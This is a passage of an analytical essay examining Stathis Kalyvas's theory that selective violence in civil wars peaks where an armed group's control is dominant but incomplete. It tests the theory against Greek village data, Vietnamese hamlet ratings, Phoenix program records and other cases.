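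will serve as an illustration. It is close to 1 where a villager's organisation is weak and close to 0 where it has full control. The next table also assumes that one organisation's control rises as the other's falls, as in Kalyvas's diagram of the results, so that the two values of *r* add up to 1. The gain is *x* − *qy*, leaving out *p*.

| Zone | Incumbent's *r* | *q* for the incumbent's supporter | Gain for the incumbent's supporter | Gain for the insurgents' supporter | Who denounces |
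|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | +32 | −67 | Incumbent's supporter |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.14 | +19 | −66 | Incumbent's supporter |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.77 | −44 | −44 | Nobody |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.99 | −66 | +19 | Insurgents' supporter |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −67 | +32 | Insurgents' supporter |

On this curve a villager starts to denounce when his own organisation's control passes about 0.66, so both villagers stay silent while the incumbent's control is between about 0.34 and 0.66. The game also predicts denunciations under full control, in zones 1 and 5. The armed group decides separately whether to act on them.

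Silence at parity does not stop people from helping both sides, since feeding guerrillas gives no neighbour's family a death to avenge.

### Where does the silence at parity come from?

At parity in the example, denouncing B lowers A's payoff by 44*p* whether or not B denounces him. Silence is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning his better choice whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Each villager could decide without thinking about the other's choice. These payoffs do not fit Kalyvas's comparison of the silence at parity to the "mutually assured destruction" of nuclear competition, in which each side holds its fire because the other would fire back.

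B's family deters A, but the family is not a player in the game. Its behaviour enters only through *q*, so the silence at parity depends on the curve chosen for *q*. If the 0.6 in the formula becomes 0.4, *q* at parity falls from 0.77 to 0.23. That is below the 0.33 threshold, so villagers on both sides denounce in the most evenly contested villages. The game assumes that retaliation is likely at parity and cannot establish it. Kalyvas acknowledges this assumption in a footnote, where he specifies that *x* is less than *qy* when *r* is 0.5.

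A reasonable argument for the assumption is that both organisations can enter the village at parity, so a bereaved family can find someone to take its revenge. But the family also has to worry about its own safety. If its members valued the denouncer's death at 33 and faced the same risks as everyone else, they would stay silent at parity too, and A would have little reason to fear them. For the threat to be credible in the example, the family must value revenge at more than 77, over twice what the original denouncer gained from his rival's death. Grief might well make them value it that much. In Greece, however, Kalyvas found that people mostly took revenge when they were unlikely to suffer retaliation, which suggests that bereaved families were cautious as well.

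The game also assumes that denouncing B first does not make B any less likely to denounce A, even though A's organisation might kill B before he can speak. If denouncing first offered protection, a villager who expected to be denounced would have a strong reason to do it, and fear could cause violence at parity instead of preventing it. Political scientists call a similar problem between armed groups or states the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to protect itself look like threats to the other. Kalyvas recognises that this reasoning predicts violence in the most contested areas, contrary to his own theory.

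Expectations about the future could have the opposite effect and silence people who are safe today. In zone 2 of the example, the incumbent's supporter denounces because *q* is only 0.14. Suppose he thinks the insurgents may soon become the stronger side, which would raise his *q* to 0.99. If he puts the chance of this at about 22 per cent, his overall risk rises to 0.33, and above that he stays silent. Kalyvas defends his assumption that villagers expect stable control with evidence that people underestimate how long civil wars last and how often control shifts, especially at the beginning. He also cites evidence that they know little about events elsewhere. A British official who visited northern Greece in 1948 thought the peasants there lived largely from day to day. The assumption is more doubtful in a village that has already changed hands several times.

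Later research has done little to settle these questions because most of it does not examine denunciation. Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, point out that Kalyvas's tests and several later ones examine the effect of territorial control on violence against civilians. Their own model leaves out the exchange between villagers and assumes that an armed group identifies defectors more accurately as its control increases. They also note that the original game has many parameters and does not include the armed group's decision to kill. Finding few killings at parity is consistent with the game, but it is equally consistent with a committee having blocked the names or with neighbours who would not have informed on each other anyway.

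## Why does selective violence peak under dominant but incomplete control?

Civilians decide whether to help the rival and whether to inform on a neighbour, but the armed group decides whether to kill. In Kalyvas's model, it kills when the benefit, *b*, exceeds the cost, *v*. The benefit is firmer control, which comes partly from removing defectors but more from deterring potential ones. The cost is that a killing may drive people who had no intention of defecting to the rival. Even people who cannot reach the rival may turn against the group if its violence seems gratuitous.

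*v* depends on how easily people can reach the rival and on whether they think obedience will keep them alive. Selective killing therefore keeps *v* low, while the model assumes that indiscriminate killing raises it wherever the rival is close enough to offer protection. Kalyvas gives no formula for *b* or *v*, so they can be compared only qualitatively.

*A Theory of Selective Violence* (Kalyvas 2012) calls selective violence a joint process. For it to occur, an armed group must have defectors to fear, information about who they are, and enough control to reach them, all in the same village. The five zones differ in which of these conditions the group lacks.

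### Who kills in each zone

In zone 1 the incumbent rules alone. Only martyrs help the insurgents there, and officials can catch them by direct monitoring, so killing would gain the incumbent very little. Kalyvas does not expect such places to be free of all coercion, since the authorities may still imprison people or punish ordinary criminals. Almost everyone in zone 1 helps the incumbent, but nobody will risk giving the insurgents names. If the insurgents attack civilians there at all, they will probably do it indiscriminately, as the Vietcong did when they bombed towns at random for a time.

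In zone 2 the incumbent is still much stronger than the insurgents, but insurgents can get in, and their committed supporters help them. The incumbent now faces defection, and its own supporters feel safe enough to denounce defectors, whom its forces can reach. Selective killing by the incumbent should therefore peak here. The insurgents have even more defectors to punish in zone 2, but nobody gives them names. They may attack indiscriminately, though Kalyvas thinks this is less likely than in zone 1.

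Kalyvas expects neither side to kill selectively at parity, in zone 3, and thinks indiscriminate killing is unlikely there too. Both sides have a strong motive to kill, because ordinary people also help the rival. But villagers keep quiet, or a local committee blocks the names they offer. If an armed group killed without names, the survivors could easily go over to the rival, which can already reach the village.

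Zones 4 and 5 reverse the roles. In zone 4 the insurgents fear defectors and neighbours are willing to name them, so the insurgents do the selective killing. In zone 5 the insurgents have almost nobody left to punish. The incumbent has no informers there and cannot safely send officials, but can still shell or raid the villages.

| Zone | Actor | Defectors it faces | Denunciations it receives | Selective violence | Indiscriminate violence |
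|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incumbent | Almost none | Mostly false, then none | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 1 | Insurgents | Nearly everyone | None | Unlikely | Likeliest here |
| 2 | Incumbent | Some | Yes | Likely | Unlikely |
| 2 | Insurgents | Many | None | Unlikely | Possible |
| 3 | Both | Many | None, or blocked | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 4 | Incumbent | Many | None | Unlikely | Possible |
| 4 | Insurgents | Some | Yes | Likely | Unlikely |
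| 5 | Incumbent | Nearly everyone | None | Unlikely | Likeliest here |
| 5 | Insurgents | Almost none | Mostly false, then none | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Lack of information alone cannot explain the predictions about indiscriminate violence. An army has no more names of enemy collaborators at parity than in zone 5, where it is shut out, yet the model predicts that it will refrain from indiscriminate violence at parity but not in zone 5. The difference must come from *v*. If the army burns a village at parity, it may lose people who were helping it. In zone 5 it has fewer people to lose because hardly anyone was helping it.

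Killing can also move a village from one zone to another. Kalyvas assumes that selective violence increases collaboration, which increases control in the next period unless one side moves troops in or out. A village in zone 2 should therefore move towards zone 1, where the killing stops. A quiet village under full control may have been violent a year earlier, and its defectors may since have died, fled or given up. Anyone testing the model has to date both the killings and the changes of control, or killings in zone 2 will appear to have happened in zone 1.

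### The four hypotheses

Kalyvas restates these predictions as Hypotheses 2 to 5. (Hypothesis 1 is about time, and holds that armed groups gradually move from indiscriminate to selective violence.) In plain words, they are:

- Hypothesis 2: The more control an armed group has, the less likely it is to use violence of either type. The incumbent should therefore kill nobody in zone 1, and the insurgents should kill nobody in zone 5.
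- Hypothesis 3: The less control a group has, the less likely it is to kill selectively, and the more likely it is that any violence it does use will be indiscriminate. This applies to insurgents in zones 1 and 2 and to incumbents in zones 4 and 5.
- Hypothesis 4: Where both sides are present but one is stronger, the stronger side does most of the killing. That means the incumbent in zone 2 and the insurgents in zone 4.
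- Hypothesis 5: At parity, neither side kills selectively.

Taken literally, the opening sentence of Hypothesis 2 implies that the incumbent should kill less in zone 2 than in zone 3, because it has more control in zone 2. This contradicts Hypotheses 4 and 5, which place the incumbent's selective killing in zone 2 and none of it in zone 3. Only Hypothesis 2's sentence about zones 1 and 5 fits the rest of the theory, so the hypothesis has to be a claim about full control. In his later review, Kalyvas avoids the problem by writing that selective violence is most likely where control is "predominant but not absolute."

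The wording of Hypothesis 2 matters when the theory is tested with a regression. Suppose the data match the predictions perfectly, with the same number of villages in each zone and selective killing by the incumbent only in zone 2. A straight line fitted to these data slopes upwards, with more killing where the incumbent has more control, because zone 2 is on the incumbent's side of the range. A researcher who took the opening sentence of Hypothesis 2 literally would expect a downward slope and wrongly reject the hypothesis.

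Even the narrower claim about full control is contentious. Kalyvas notes that extensive literature, including work by the political scientist R. J. Rummel, links strong authoritarian states to high levels of violence. He replies that state terror and violence in civil war follow different logics. A state that faces no rival can turn its power directly into violence, whereas his theory concerns groups that kill to stop people from helping a rival.

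### Why don't denunciations lead to killing under full control?

The denunciation game predicts denunciations in zones 1 and 5, which are under full control, as well as in zones 2 and 4. This creates another difficulty, because if armed groups acted on all these reports, zones 1 and 5 would be among the most violent.

Kalyvas argues that armed groups ignore accusations made where their rival is absent. Hardly anyone there can be working for the rival, so a group will assume that most accusations are false. People stop making them after the group has failed to act on a few rounds.

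A denunciation is less reliable in zone 1 than in zone 2, even if neighbours are equally honest in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a village has 1,000 people, and that a defector has a 40 per cent chance of being denounced and an innocent person a 2 per cent chance, because some neighbours hold grudges. If the village is in zone 2 and has 50 defectors, the incumbent will receive about 20 true names and 19 false ones. If it is in zone 1 and has only 2 defectors, the incumbent will receive about 20 false names and, on average, less than one true one. An incumbent that killed everyone named in zone 1 would therefore kill about 25 innocent people for each defector.

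The game alone does not support the claim that people then stop denouncing. If the group never acts on a report, denouncing a neighbour brings neither reward nor danger, so the villager has no reason to prefer silence. A small drawback, such as the shame of informing or the trouble of going to an official, would be enough to make people stop.

A harder problem is that some strong states did act on denunciations. Kalyvas observes that almost all studies of denunciation concern Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, because their archives survived. People in both countries kept informing on one another even though their governments had far more control than most parties to a civil war. In 1941 the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, found that husbands and wives were denouncing each other for private ends. Its Berlin headquarters tried to filter these accusations rather than ignore them, by making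 married denouncers state under oath whether divorce proceedings had begun or were planned. One historian of Stalin's Soviet Union found that false accusers there faced few or no consequences.

The theory does not cover terror by unchallenged governments, but these cases show that an authority in full control may not be sceptical of accusations. The prediction for zones 1 and 5 holds only if the authority cares whether accusations are true, or at least believes it has few enemies left.

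### Why the peak falls short of parity

Defectors become more common and information scarcer as control weakens, but these two trends alone do not explain why the incumbent's selective violence peaks in zone 2. Let *c* be the incumbent's control, falling in equal steps from 1 in zone 1 to 0 in zone 5. Suppose that a share 1 − *c* of people help the insurgents and that the incumbent can identify a fraction *c* of them. It can then identify a share *c*(1 − *c*) of the population as defectors. That share is 0 in zone 1, about 0.19 in zone 2 and 0.25 in zone 3, so the incumbent would have the most people to kill in zone 3, where the two sides have equal control.

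The peak moves to zone 2 only if the incumbent stops receiving information before its control falls to parity. In the earlier illustration of the denunciation game, a villager informed only when his own side's control passed about 0.66. If the incumbent receives no names below that level, its figure for zone 2 stays at 0.19 and its figure for zone 3 drops to zero. A shortage of defectors is enough to keep selective violence low under full control, but low violence at parity depends on a sharp fall in denunciations or on committees that block them. An army that could get names from another source at parity would have strong reason to use them.

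### How killing the wrong people can still deter

Selective violence keeps *v* low only if obedient people feel safe, but armed groups often kill people who have done nothing. Checking accusations takes time and an efficient bureaucracy, which groups rarely have in contested places. An Italian partisan in the Second World War said that if his side killed suspects on minimal evidence, it might condemn innocent people, but if it waited, the proof of a betrayal might be the death or arrest of a comrade. In 2003 the Colombian government arrested seventy-four people in the small town of Cartagena del Chairá after one man denounced them. Many local people accused him of malice.

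Once armed groups have a list of names, they often fall back on profiling and look for visible signs of disloyalty. In one Greek village the rebels killed the mayor, probably because the brother of a woman he had falsely promised to marry had denounced him. As mayor he also met the occupation authorities often, and Kalyvas thinks this may have been the deciding factor. The people most at risk were those who had personal enemies and also appeared disloyal.

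The Irish Republican Army's campaign against informers gives the clearest evidence that killings can deter informing even when they often hit the wrong people. Peter Hart compared IRA killings with British records and found few real informers among the victims. He also found that most real informers were never suspected or punished. British intelligence concluded in a 1921 report that in every case but one the victim had given the British no information, yet it judged the IRA's war on informers highly effective. The British were well placed to know who had informed for them and had no wish to flatter the IRA, although officers who had failed to recruit informers might have used its terror as an excuse.

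The Phoenix Program in Vietnam is a more difficult case. The South Vietnamese government and its American allies used it to coordinate intelligence on the Vietcong's clandestine organisation. Its database listed more than 73,000 suspects, of whom 15,438 had been killed. From 1971 the staff marked suspects as "confirmed" if three independent sources, or one irrefutable source, identified them as Vietcong agents. Kalyvas and Kocher found that about 4.5 per cent of confirmed suspects had been killed, compared with 20 per cent of unconfirmed ones. About 94 per cent of the confirmed suspects were still at large.

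They argued that this happened because real agents knew they were in danger and had an organisation to hide them, while innocent people were easy to find. They assumed that the two lists differed mainly in the share of real agents on them, and that agents were equally likely to be captured or killed whether or not the staff had confirmed them. From this they estimated that the program killed or captured at least thirty-eight innocent people for every Vietcong agent. The estimates for killings alone vary much more, from about 4.7 innocent people per agent to no agents among the dead.

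Later work on the same database makes these estimates doubtful. Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, found that about 65 per cent of the records described people who had already defected, or whom government forces had already killed or captured, when staff created the record. One man who had not been on any blacklist defected in March 1971, and staff added him to the database four days later. Staff used a different worksheet for people still at large, whose records formed what Douglass describes as a growing wish list. If staff confirmed mainly people on the wish list, confirmed suspects would look very safe even if Phoenix caught agents as easily as it caught innocent people.

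Kalyvas and Kocher considered a related objection, that suspects had to survive long enough for the staff to confirm them. They replied that the staff kept collecting information on prisoners, yet prisoners were less likely than the dead to be confirmed. This reply is weaker if the staff rarely went back to confirm people already in custody. Other observers also reported that Phoenix often targeted the wrong people, but the ratio of thirty-eight to one depends heavily on how the staff filled in their forms.

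It is also unclear whether Phoenix deterred anyone. Kalyvas's book cites accounts that describe it as both inaccurate and very effective. A year later, Kalyvas and Kocher suggested it may have been counterproductive, but acknowledged that they could not measure its effect on insurgent recruitment. The IRA is therefore the better example of deterrence, although the evidence is an intelligence service's judgement, not a count of informers before and after the killings.

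### Making people believe that the victims were guilty

Kalyvas attributes deterrence to what he calls a perception of credible selection. People have to believe that the group can find defectors and usually punishes the right ones, and they can believe this even when it is false. He gives three conditions under which a mix of correct and mistaken killings will sustain the belief.

One factor is the presence of local agents. If people think informers are everywhere, they tend to assume that a victim must have done something. The Shining Path used the slogan "the party has a thousand eyes and a thousand ears." How much its informers actually learned hardly mattered, as long as villagers believed they were there.

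Local agents also have to prevent blatant mistakes, such as killing a well-known supporter of the group that ordered the killing. A victim's family will seldom accept that he was guilty, but they may be too frightened to protest, and neighbours may discount what they say. If the whole village knows that the victim was innocent, the killing loses its deterrent effect.

Finally, real defection has to be secret, so nobody can check the accusation. When the Vietcong killed four people in one village as paid government agents, a villager said nobody could work out whether the charge was true. An Algerian recalled hearing that the independence movement had killed people he would never have taken for traitors. He concluded that they must have been traitors, since the movement had executed them.

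The effect on a potential defector can be large. Suppose a village of 1,000 people has 50 defectors, and the incumbent kills 20 people, only 5 of whom are defectors. The real risk to a defector is 5 in 50, or 10 per cent. The ordinary person in the earlier example would defect at any risk below about 17 per cent, so the killings would not deter such a person if they knew the facts. But if the villagers guess correctly that there are 50 defectors and believe that all 20 victims were among them, they will put the risk at 40 per cent, which is enough to deter that person. The 15 mistaken killings account for 30 of those 40 percentage points.

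The same reasoning implies that a group could kill at random and pretend to select its victims, a point Kalyvas credits to the sociologist Diego Gambetta. In practice, the group would soon kill people whom everyone knew to be innocent. To prevent that, it would need a network of local agents, who would also catch some real defectors.

The belief sometimes collapses. Villagers in Vietcong areas complained about the killing of people they knew to be innocent. On the government side, a Vietnamese village chief said that false denunciations and extortion by corrupt officials had driven many people to the Vietcong even though they disliked it. A Guatemalan woman said she joined the guerrillas because she feared a personal enemy would denounce her to the army. In cases like these, killing or arresting the wrong people raises *v*, just as indiscriminate violence does.

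Kalyvas's conditions for selective violence are easiest to meet under dominant but incomplete control. An incumbent in zone 2 can keep agents in the village, and people who help the insurgents there have to hide it. At parity, the incumbent's agents are in danger, and killing a few people for helping both sides may look arbitrary because so many do it. Kalyvas attributes the calm at parity mainly to the shortage of collaborators' names, but even a group that obtained names there would find it harder to make its killings look selective.

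### Rival views of the most contested places

Several other theories predict that violence will peak at parity. According to the security dilemma, two sides that fear each other have most reason to strike first where neither has the upper hand. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that violence appears where power is in jeopardy, and Kalyvas takes this to imply that the most contested places should be the most violent. Theories based on revenge or political polarisation can predict the same, since authority is weakest at parity and the population is divided between the two sides.

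Kalyvas agrees that armed groups have a strong motive to kill at parity, but he argues that they don't know whom to kill. In a conventional war, the violence takes place at the front line, where soldiers can see the enemy. The equivalent in an irregular war is a village where both sides come and go, and he expects it to be peaceful for civilians because nobody will inform on anyone to either side. Under full control, villagers could denounce their enemies most safely, but the armed group has little reason to kill the people they name.

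Kalyvas and Arendt disagree only on whether violence keeps rising as the threat to an incumbent's power grows. In zone 2, insurgents come and go and some villagers help them, so the incumbent's power is already in jeopardy, and killing there fits Arendt's idea that violence is a response to a threat. Data from parity villages could settle the disagreement, but comparing zones 1 and 2 could not, because both views predict more killing in zone 2.

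The security dilemma is a more plausible explanation where people can recognise their enemies without help. Kalyvas accepts that an armed group may need no private information when ethnicity or well-known political loyalties identify its targets. In July 1936, at the start of the Spanish Civil War, the civil guard and local rightists in Fuenmayor took thirty labour leaders to the cemetery and shot them. In the neighbouring town of La Campana, leftists burned fifteen landowners and the parish priest alive. Everybody already knew who the victims were, so the killers did not need a denunciation to identify them.

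Public identities such as ethnicity become less useful for telling who supports whom once an armed group accepts help from people who share its opponent's identity. During the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya, the British armed a Home Guard of Kikuyu, the rebels' own ethnic group, which grew to 20,000 men. Being Kikuyu then no longer showed which side a person was helping, and the British again needed informers. The prediction of calm at parity therefore applies to places where the two sides' helpers can't be told apart by public identity. This includes some ethnic wars, but not the opening massacres of a war between known opponents.

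The rival views also lead to different expectations about whole wars. If vulnerability causes killing, a long stalemate with many evenly contested villages should be especially bloody. Kalyvas expects such a war to kill relatively few civilians. He expects the deadliest wars to have a great deal of indiscriminate violence, or frequent shifts in control that leave many villages in zones 2 and 4. In the parts of El Salvador that Elisabeth Wood studied, violence was low during a stalemate late in the war. This fits his expectation, although evidence from one region is not enough to establish that the stalemate kept violence low.

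## Did killings in Greece and Vietnam follow the predicted pattern?

Kalyvas tested his predictions on two sets of village data, and in both the killings broadly followed the pattern he expected. One set comes from his fieldwork in the Argolid, in Greece. The other, which he analysed with Matthew Kocher, consists of American officers' ratings of hamlets in South Vietnam. Testing the theory requires first establishing who controlled each place, which is much harder to observe than whether someone was killed there.

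### Measuring control

Kalyvas (2012), in *Empirics I*, calls measuring control the most significant empirical challenge. His indicators include which armed actors are present in a place at a given time and how much access they have to it. His ideal measure comes from Jeffrey Race, a scholar of the Vietnam War, who proposed using the probability that a certain event will not happen in a given area and period, such as hostile outsiders moving through a hamlet between six in the evening and six in the morning. If guerrillas pass through on 3 nights out of 30, the government's control by this measure is 0.9.

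A researcher would have to apply Race's measure separately to each side. Suppose both armies enter one village on half of all nights, and neither ever enters a second village. Each side scores 0.5 in the contested village and 1 in the neglected one. On a single scale from full incumbent control to full insurgent control, both villages would probably fall in the middle. Kalyvas's prediction for parity applies only to the contested village, since he assumes that one side moves in when the other leaves. The neglected village would also be peaceful, but only because neither side was present.

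### Sixty-one villages in the Argolid

In 1940 the Argolid had three counties. Kalyvas studied Argos and Nafplia and left out the third, which included Ermioni, the town that voted by secret ballot to deport some of its residents. According to *Coding Protocols* (Kalyvas 2012), he included every rural commune in the two counties except two in the far east, which had close ties to the omitted county. He also counted hamlets with more than 200 people as separate villages, with a few exceptions for places that were unusually independent or were effectively part of a larger village nearby. This gave him sixty-one villages.

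Much of the book relies on examples from many wars, and an author who chooses examples can usually find some that fit. The Argolid study reduces this problem by covering nearly every village, whether peaceful or violent. Kalyvas also compiled a list of villages from across Greece to check the Argolid results. This check matters because a theory tends to fit the places that suggested it, and Manesi and Gerbesi, the villages whose different fates open the book, are in the Argolid.

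Kalyvas used interviews, judicial archives and secondary works to reconstruct the course of the war in each village. He describes the results as "broadly supportive" of the theory. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, he reports that selective killings were more likely in places that one side controlled mostly but not fully than in places it controlled fully.

Kalyvas quotes the writer Kevin Andrews, who asked someone in Greece whether the Right or the Left had committed more crimes. The person answered that whichever side had the most power in a district also had the most opportunity to commit them. This fits Kalyvas's account of which side does the killing. But opportunity alone would make fully controlled villages the most dangerous, as common sense might suggest, whereas Kalyvas predicts the opposite.

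Sixty-one villages are not many to divide among five zones. With an even split, each zone would have about twelve villages at any one time, and one more village with a killing would raise that zone's share of violent villages by about 8 percentage points. Following the villages over time gives more observations, but what happens in a village depends partly on what happened there before.

### Where the Greek predictions failed

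In some Argolid villages, the theory predicted selective killings that never took place. Kalyvas attributes this to reciprocity between neighbours who had spared one another in an earlier crisis. Other villages had more violence than the theory predicted, which he attributes to a desire for revenge.

He offered both explanations after he had the results. Reciprocity can explain why a village that escaped violence once escaped it again, but not why it escaped the first time. A more convincing test would use the early conduct of villages in another region to predict which of them would stay calm later.

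Revenge may be a bigger problem for the theory. Villagers mostly took revenge when retaliation was unlikely. Retaliation is unlikely where one side has full control, but Kalyvas expects armed groups to ignore accusations there. If the unexpected killings happened in those areas, the theory correctly predicted how villagers would behave but not how armed groups would respond.

### Could the killings have influenced the coding of control?

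Kalyvas defines control without reference to killings, but his measurements of the two may not be independent. He gathered the evidence on both himself, partly through interviews held roughly 50 years after the events. A villager who remembers that the partisans shot a neighbour for informing may infer that the partisans were strong in the village but not secure, and describe it that way. Someone from a village without any deaths may remember it as firmly held. Memories like these could produce the predicted pattern even if control had no effect on killing.

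Documents from the time would help, but the judicial archives probably have their own bias. The anti-Communist side won the civil war, and its courts had more reason to investigate killings by the insurgents than killings by the incumbent. Any incumbent killings missing from the archives would matter most in zone 2, where the model predicts them.

Kalyvas also studied Almopia, an ethnically divided region of northern Greece. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, he reports that violence was considerably less widespread there than in the Argolid, even though the animosity between ethnic groups was real. He attributes the difference to the two sides' resources, how militarised the conflict was, and the incumbents' ability to move people out of the mountains to places near well-defended towns. Such moves put more people in zone 1, where the model predicts little killing. Ethnic division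 also seemed to deter violence where control was contested. Kalyvas warns against generalising from this comparison, which concerns the overall level of violence in two regions and does not test the five zones.

### How American officers rated hamlets

The Vietnamese records cover far more places. The United States created the Hamlet Evaluation System during the war to track "pacification", its term for bringing the countryside under government control. According to Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, an army officer with the rank of major or above lived in each district with a small American staff. He filled in detailed questionnaires about every village and hamlet in the district, some monthly and others quarterly. The median district covered 377 square kilometres and had thirty-six hamlets. Kocher and colleagues compare the officer's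 task to that of a sheriff who has to identify the dangerous neighbourhoods in a small American county.

A computer turned the answers into ratings by combining related questions into narrow indices, then combining those into broader ones. The method included Bayesian updating, in which each answer shifts the estimated odds that a hamlet belongs in a particular class. Dell and Querubin report in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2017) that the overall security score drew on 169 questions about security, politics and the economy. The score could take any value from 1 to 5, and the computer rounded it to the nearest whole number before printing it.

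Kocher and colleagues measured control with a narrower index of the presence and activity of Vietcong military units near each hamlet. Its five levels run from full government control to full insurgent control, with contested hamlets in the middle, so they correspond roughly to Kalyvas's zones. Kocher and colleagues accept that nobody can observe control directly, because insurgents are always partly hidden, but argue that combining many answers averages out the errors in individual ones. This works for random errors, but not if an officer's general impression of a hamlet influenced all his answers.

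About 57 per cent of hamlets had the same rating in December 1969 as in July. The published counts imply that about 38 per cent moved by one level and 5 per cent by more. Control had changed in some of these hamlets, while others may have moved because an officer judged them differently. Random errors in the ratings should blur differences between neighbouring levels, so a peak that is still visible is probably larger in reality.

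### Vietcong killings and government bombing

Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, found that the Vietcong used selective violence mainly in hamlets where they had predominant but not full control. Kalyvas later wrote that such violence was much more common there than in hamlets that the Vietcong fully controlled, that were contested, or where the government had more control than the Vietcong. This matches his predictions for insurgents.

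Violence was less common in the most contested hamlets, which counts against Arendt's view and the security dilemma. Something seems to have restrained the Vietcong there, but the hamlet ratings do not show what it was.

Government and American forces bombed and shelled hamlets most heavily where the Vietcong had full control. According to Kocher and colleagues, the data from the 2009 study show about ten times as much bombing in these hamlets as in those under full government control, and about four times as much as in the most contested ones. Their own article gives counts for September 1969, which the table below groups by each hamlet's July rating.

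| Control in July 1969 | Hamlets | Hamlets with an air strike within 2 km in September | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full government | 1,103 | 10 | 1% |
| Moderate government | 2,865 | 135 | 5% |
| Contested | 3,161 | 249 | 8% |
| Moderate insurgent | 2,237 | 213 | 10% |
| Full insurgent | 709 | 289 | 41% |

The share of hamlets with a strike nearby jumps under full insurgent control, as Kalyvas would expect. However, it rises with each step towards insurgent control and does not dip at parity, where he thinks indiscriminate violence is especially unwise. Contested hamlets also outnumbered fully insurgent ones by more than four to one, so almost as many of them had a strike nearby. Some of those strikes were probably meant for neighbouring hamlets, because a single sortie could count against every hamlet within two kilometres.

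Officers made the ratings in the table two months before the September bombing, so the ratings cannot reflect it. Planners later used hamlet security scores to help allocate weekly bombing missions, which would make bombing and rated control hard to separate. But Dell and Querubin note that the military did not circulate the scores it computed during the 1969 pilot.

The US bombing of South Vietnam may not belong in a test of Kalyvas's theory, which covers only intentional killings. Kocher and colleagues found no direct evidence that the United States set out to terrorise civilians across South Vietnam, though some units may have done so. They classify the bombing as indiscriminate because it hit areas where civilians were known to live and could not distinguish Vietcong supporters from other people.

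If pilots were trying to hit Vietcong units, most bombs would fall near those units whether or not commanders worried about driving civilians to the enemy. The rules of engagement could have had a similar effect, since they were looser in "free-fire zones", which officially contained no friendly forces or population. So although the bombing fits the prediction about where indiscriminate violence occurs, it is weak evidence for Kalyvas's explanation of why armed groups hold back elsewhere.

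### What the advisers could not see

Critics have argued since the war that the hamlet ratings made the American effort look more successful than it was. Kocher and colleagues reply that general optimism should make little difference because they compare hamlets with one another, and that officers rated many hamlets as Vietcong for months or years. This doesn't rule out the possibility that officers were most optimistic about the hamlets they were working hardest to pacify. Dell and Querubin provide some independent support for the ratings. They found that bombing strengthened the Vietcong, and opinion surveys and armed forces records showed patterns similar to those in the hamlet data.

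The reports of bombing came from pilots, who had no part in rating the hamlets. The finding about Vietcong violence is more open to bias, because Kalyvas and Kocher used the Hamlet Evaluation System to study both violence and control. An officer who heard about an assassination might have rated the hamlet as less secure because of it. This would make Vietcong violence seem to rise with Vietcong control, but it would not explain why the violence fell again under full control.

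Under-reporting could explain that fall. Officers had the least access to fully Vietcong hamlets, and Kalyvas's theory implies that almost nobody there would tell the incumbent anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Vietcong killed someone in 5 per cent of contested hamlets, 10 per cent of the hamlets they dominated and 15 per cent of those they fully controlled. If officers heard about 90, 80 and 30 per cent of these cases, their records would show killings in 4.5, 8 and 4.5 per cent of hamlets. Killing would then appear to peak in zone 4, even though it increased with Vietcong control.

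Underreporting is less likely to explain the relative calm in contested hamlets. Officials could reach those hamlets more easily than the ones the Vietcong dominated, so they should have heard about a larger share of the killings there. Better reporting from the dominated hamlets would probably widen the gap between the two. The low rate in contested hamlets is therefore a firmer finding than the low rate under full Vietcong control.

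The evidence is weakened by ambiguous middle ratings, which could describe hamlets that both sides often entered or hamlets that neither visited much. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that published a jury's praise for the study, describes the most contested areas as places "where neither side has control", which would fit both kinds of hamlet. Records of how often each side's forces entered would distinguish the two, and the theory would pass a stricter test if the hamlets that both sides often entered were also calm.

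### Government killings and the missing denunciations

The Vietnam study compares selective violence by the insurgents with indiscriminate violence by the government and its American allies, so it does not show whether the government's own selective killings peaked in zone 2. Douglass found that government targeting was concentrated in contested and partly rebel-held areas instead.

Counting air strikes and shells can also hide choices the Vietcong made. In their article on free riding, Kalyvas and Kocher mention that the Vietcong punished tax evaders by forcing them to stay in hamlets that the government army was shelling. The Vietcong had singled these people out for something they had done, but their deaths would look like indiscriminate government violence.

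Neither test measures denunciation systematically. The Vietnamese result shows a relationship between control and killing, but the explanation that informers link the two comes from Kalyvas's theory. Armed groups also choose which places to hold, so whatever drew the Vietcong to a hamlet may also have affected the killing there.

The Vietcong may also have needed no informers for some killings, since everyone knew who the village chief was. Guards could protect officials where the government was dominant, and most officials would have fled or died where the Vietcong had complete control. Officials who remained where the Vietcong were dominant but not in complete control would have been exposed, which could produce a peak in zone 4 without any denunciations. This explanation works less well at parity, where officials were still present and the Vietcong could reach them at night.

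A better test would separate victims who openly worked for the government from those the Vietcong accused of secretly helping it. If Kalyvas's explanation is right, the peak in zone 4 must appear among the accused secret helpers, because the Vietcong would have needed neighbours to name them.

The Greek evidence shows more directly how villagers denounced their neighbours to armed groups, because Kalyvas could sometimes identify a probable denouncer, as he did for the village mayor whom the rebels killed. Such cases show how a denunciation could lead to a killing, but they cannot show that fear kept other villagers quiet where the two sides had equal control. A researcher would need records of the tips each side received from each village, including those it ignored, to show that.

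## Why do some wars depart from the pattern?

In several wars, armed groups killed selectively in places where Kalyvas would expect nobody to inform for them. Some groups also kept killing after driving their rivals out. It helps to sort these departures by the assumption that failed, because some failures weaken the theory more than others.

### Names from outside the neighbourhood

Barrancabermeja is an oil-refining river port in northeastern Colombia. Leftist guerrillas, chiefly the ELN and the FARC, dominated most of it until right-wing paramilitaries began to take it over in 1998. The paramilitaries count as incumbents because state forces at least tolerated them. Gonzalo Vargas (2009), in *Urban Irregular Warfare and Violence Against Civilians*, applied Kalyvas's model to the takeover and concluded that the model helped explain why civilians died but failed to predict some of what happened.

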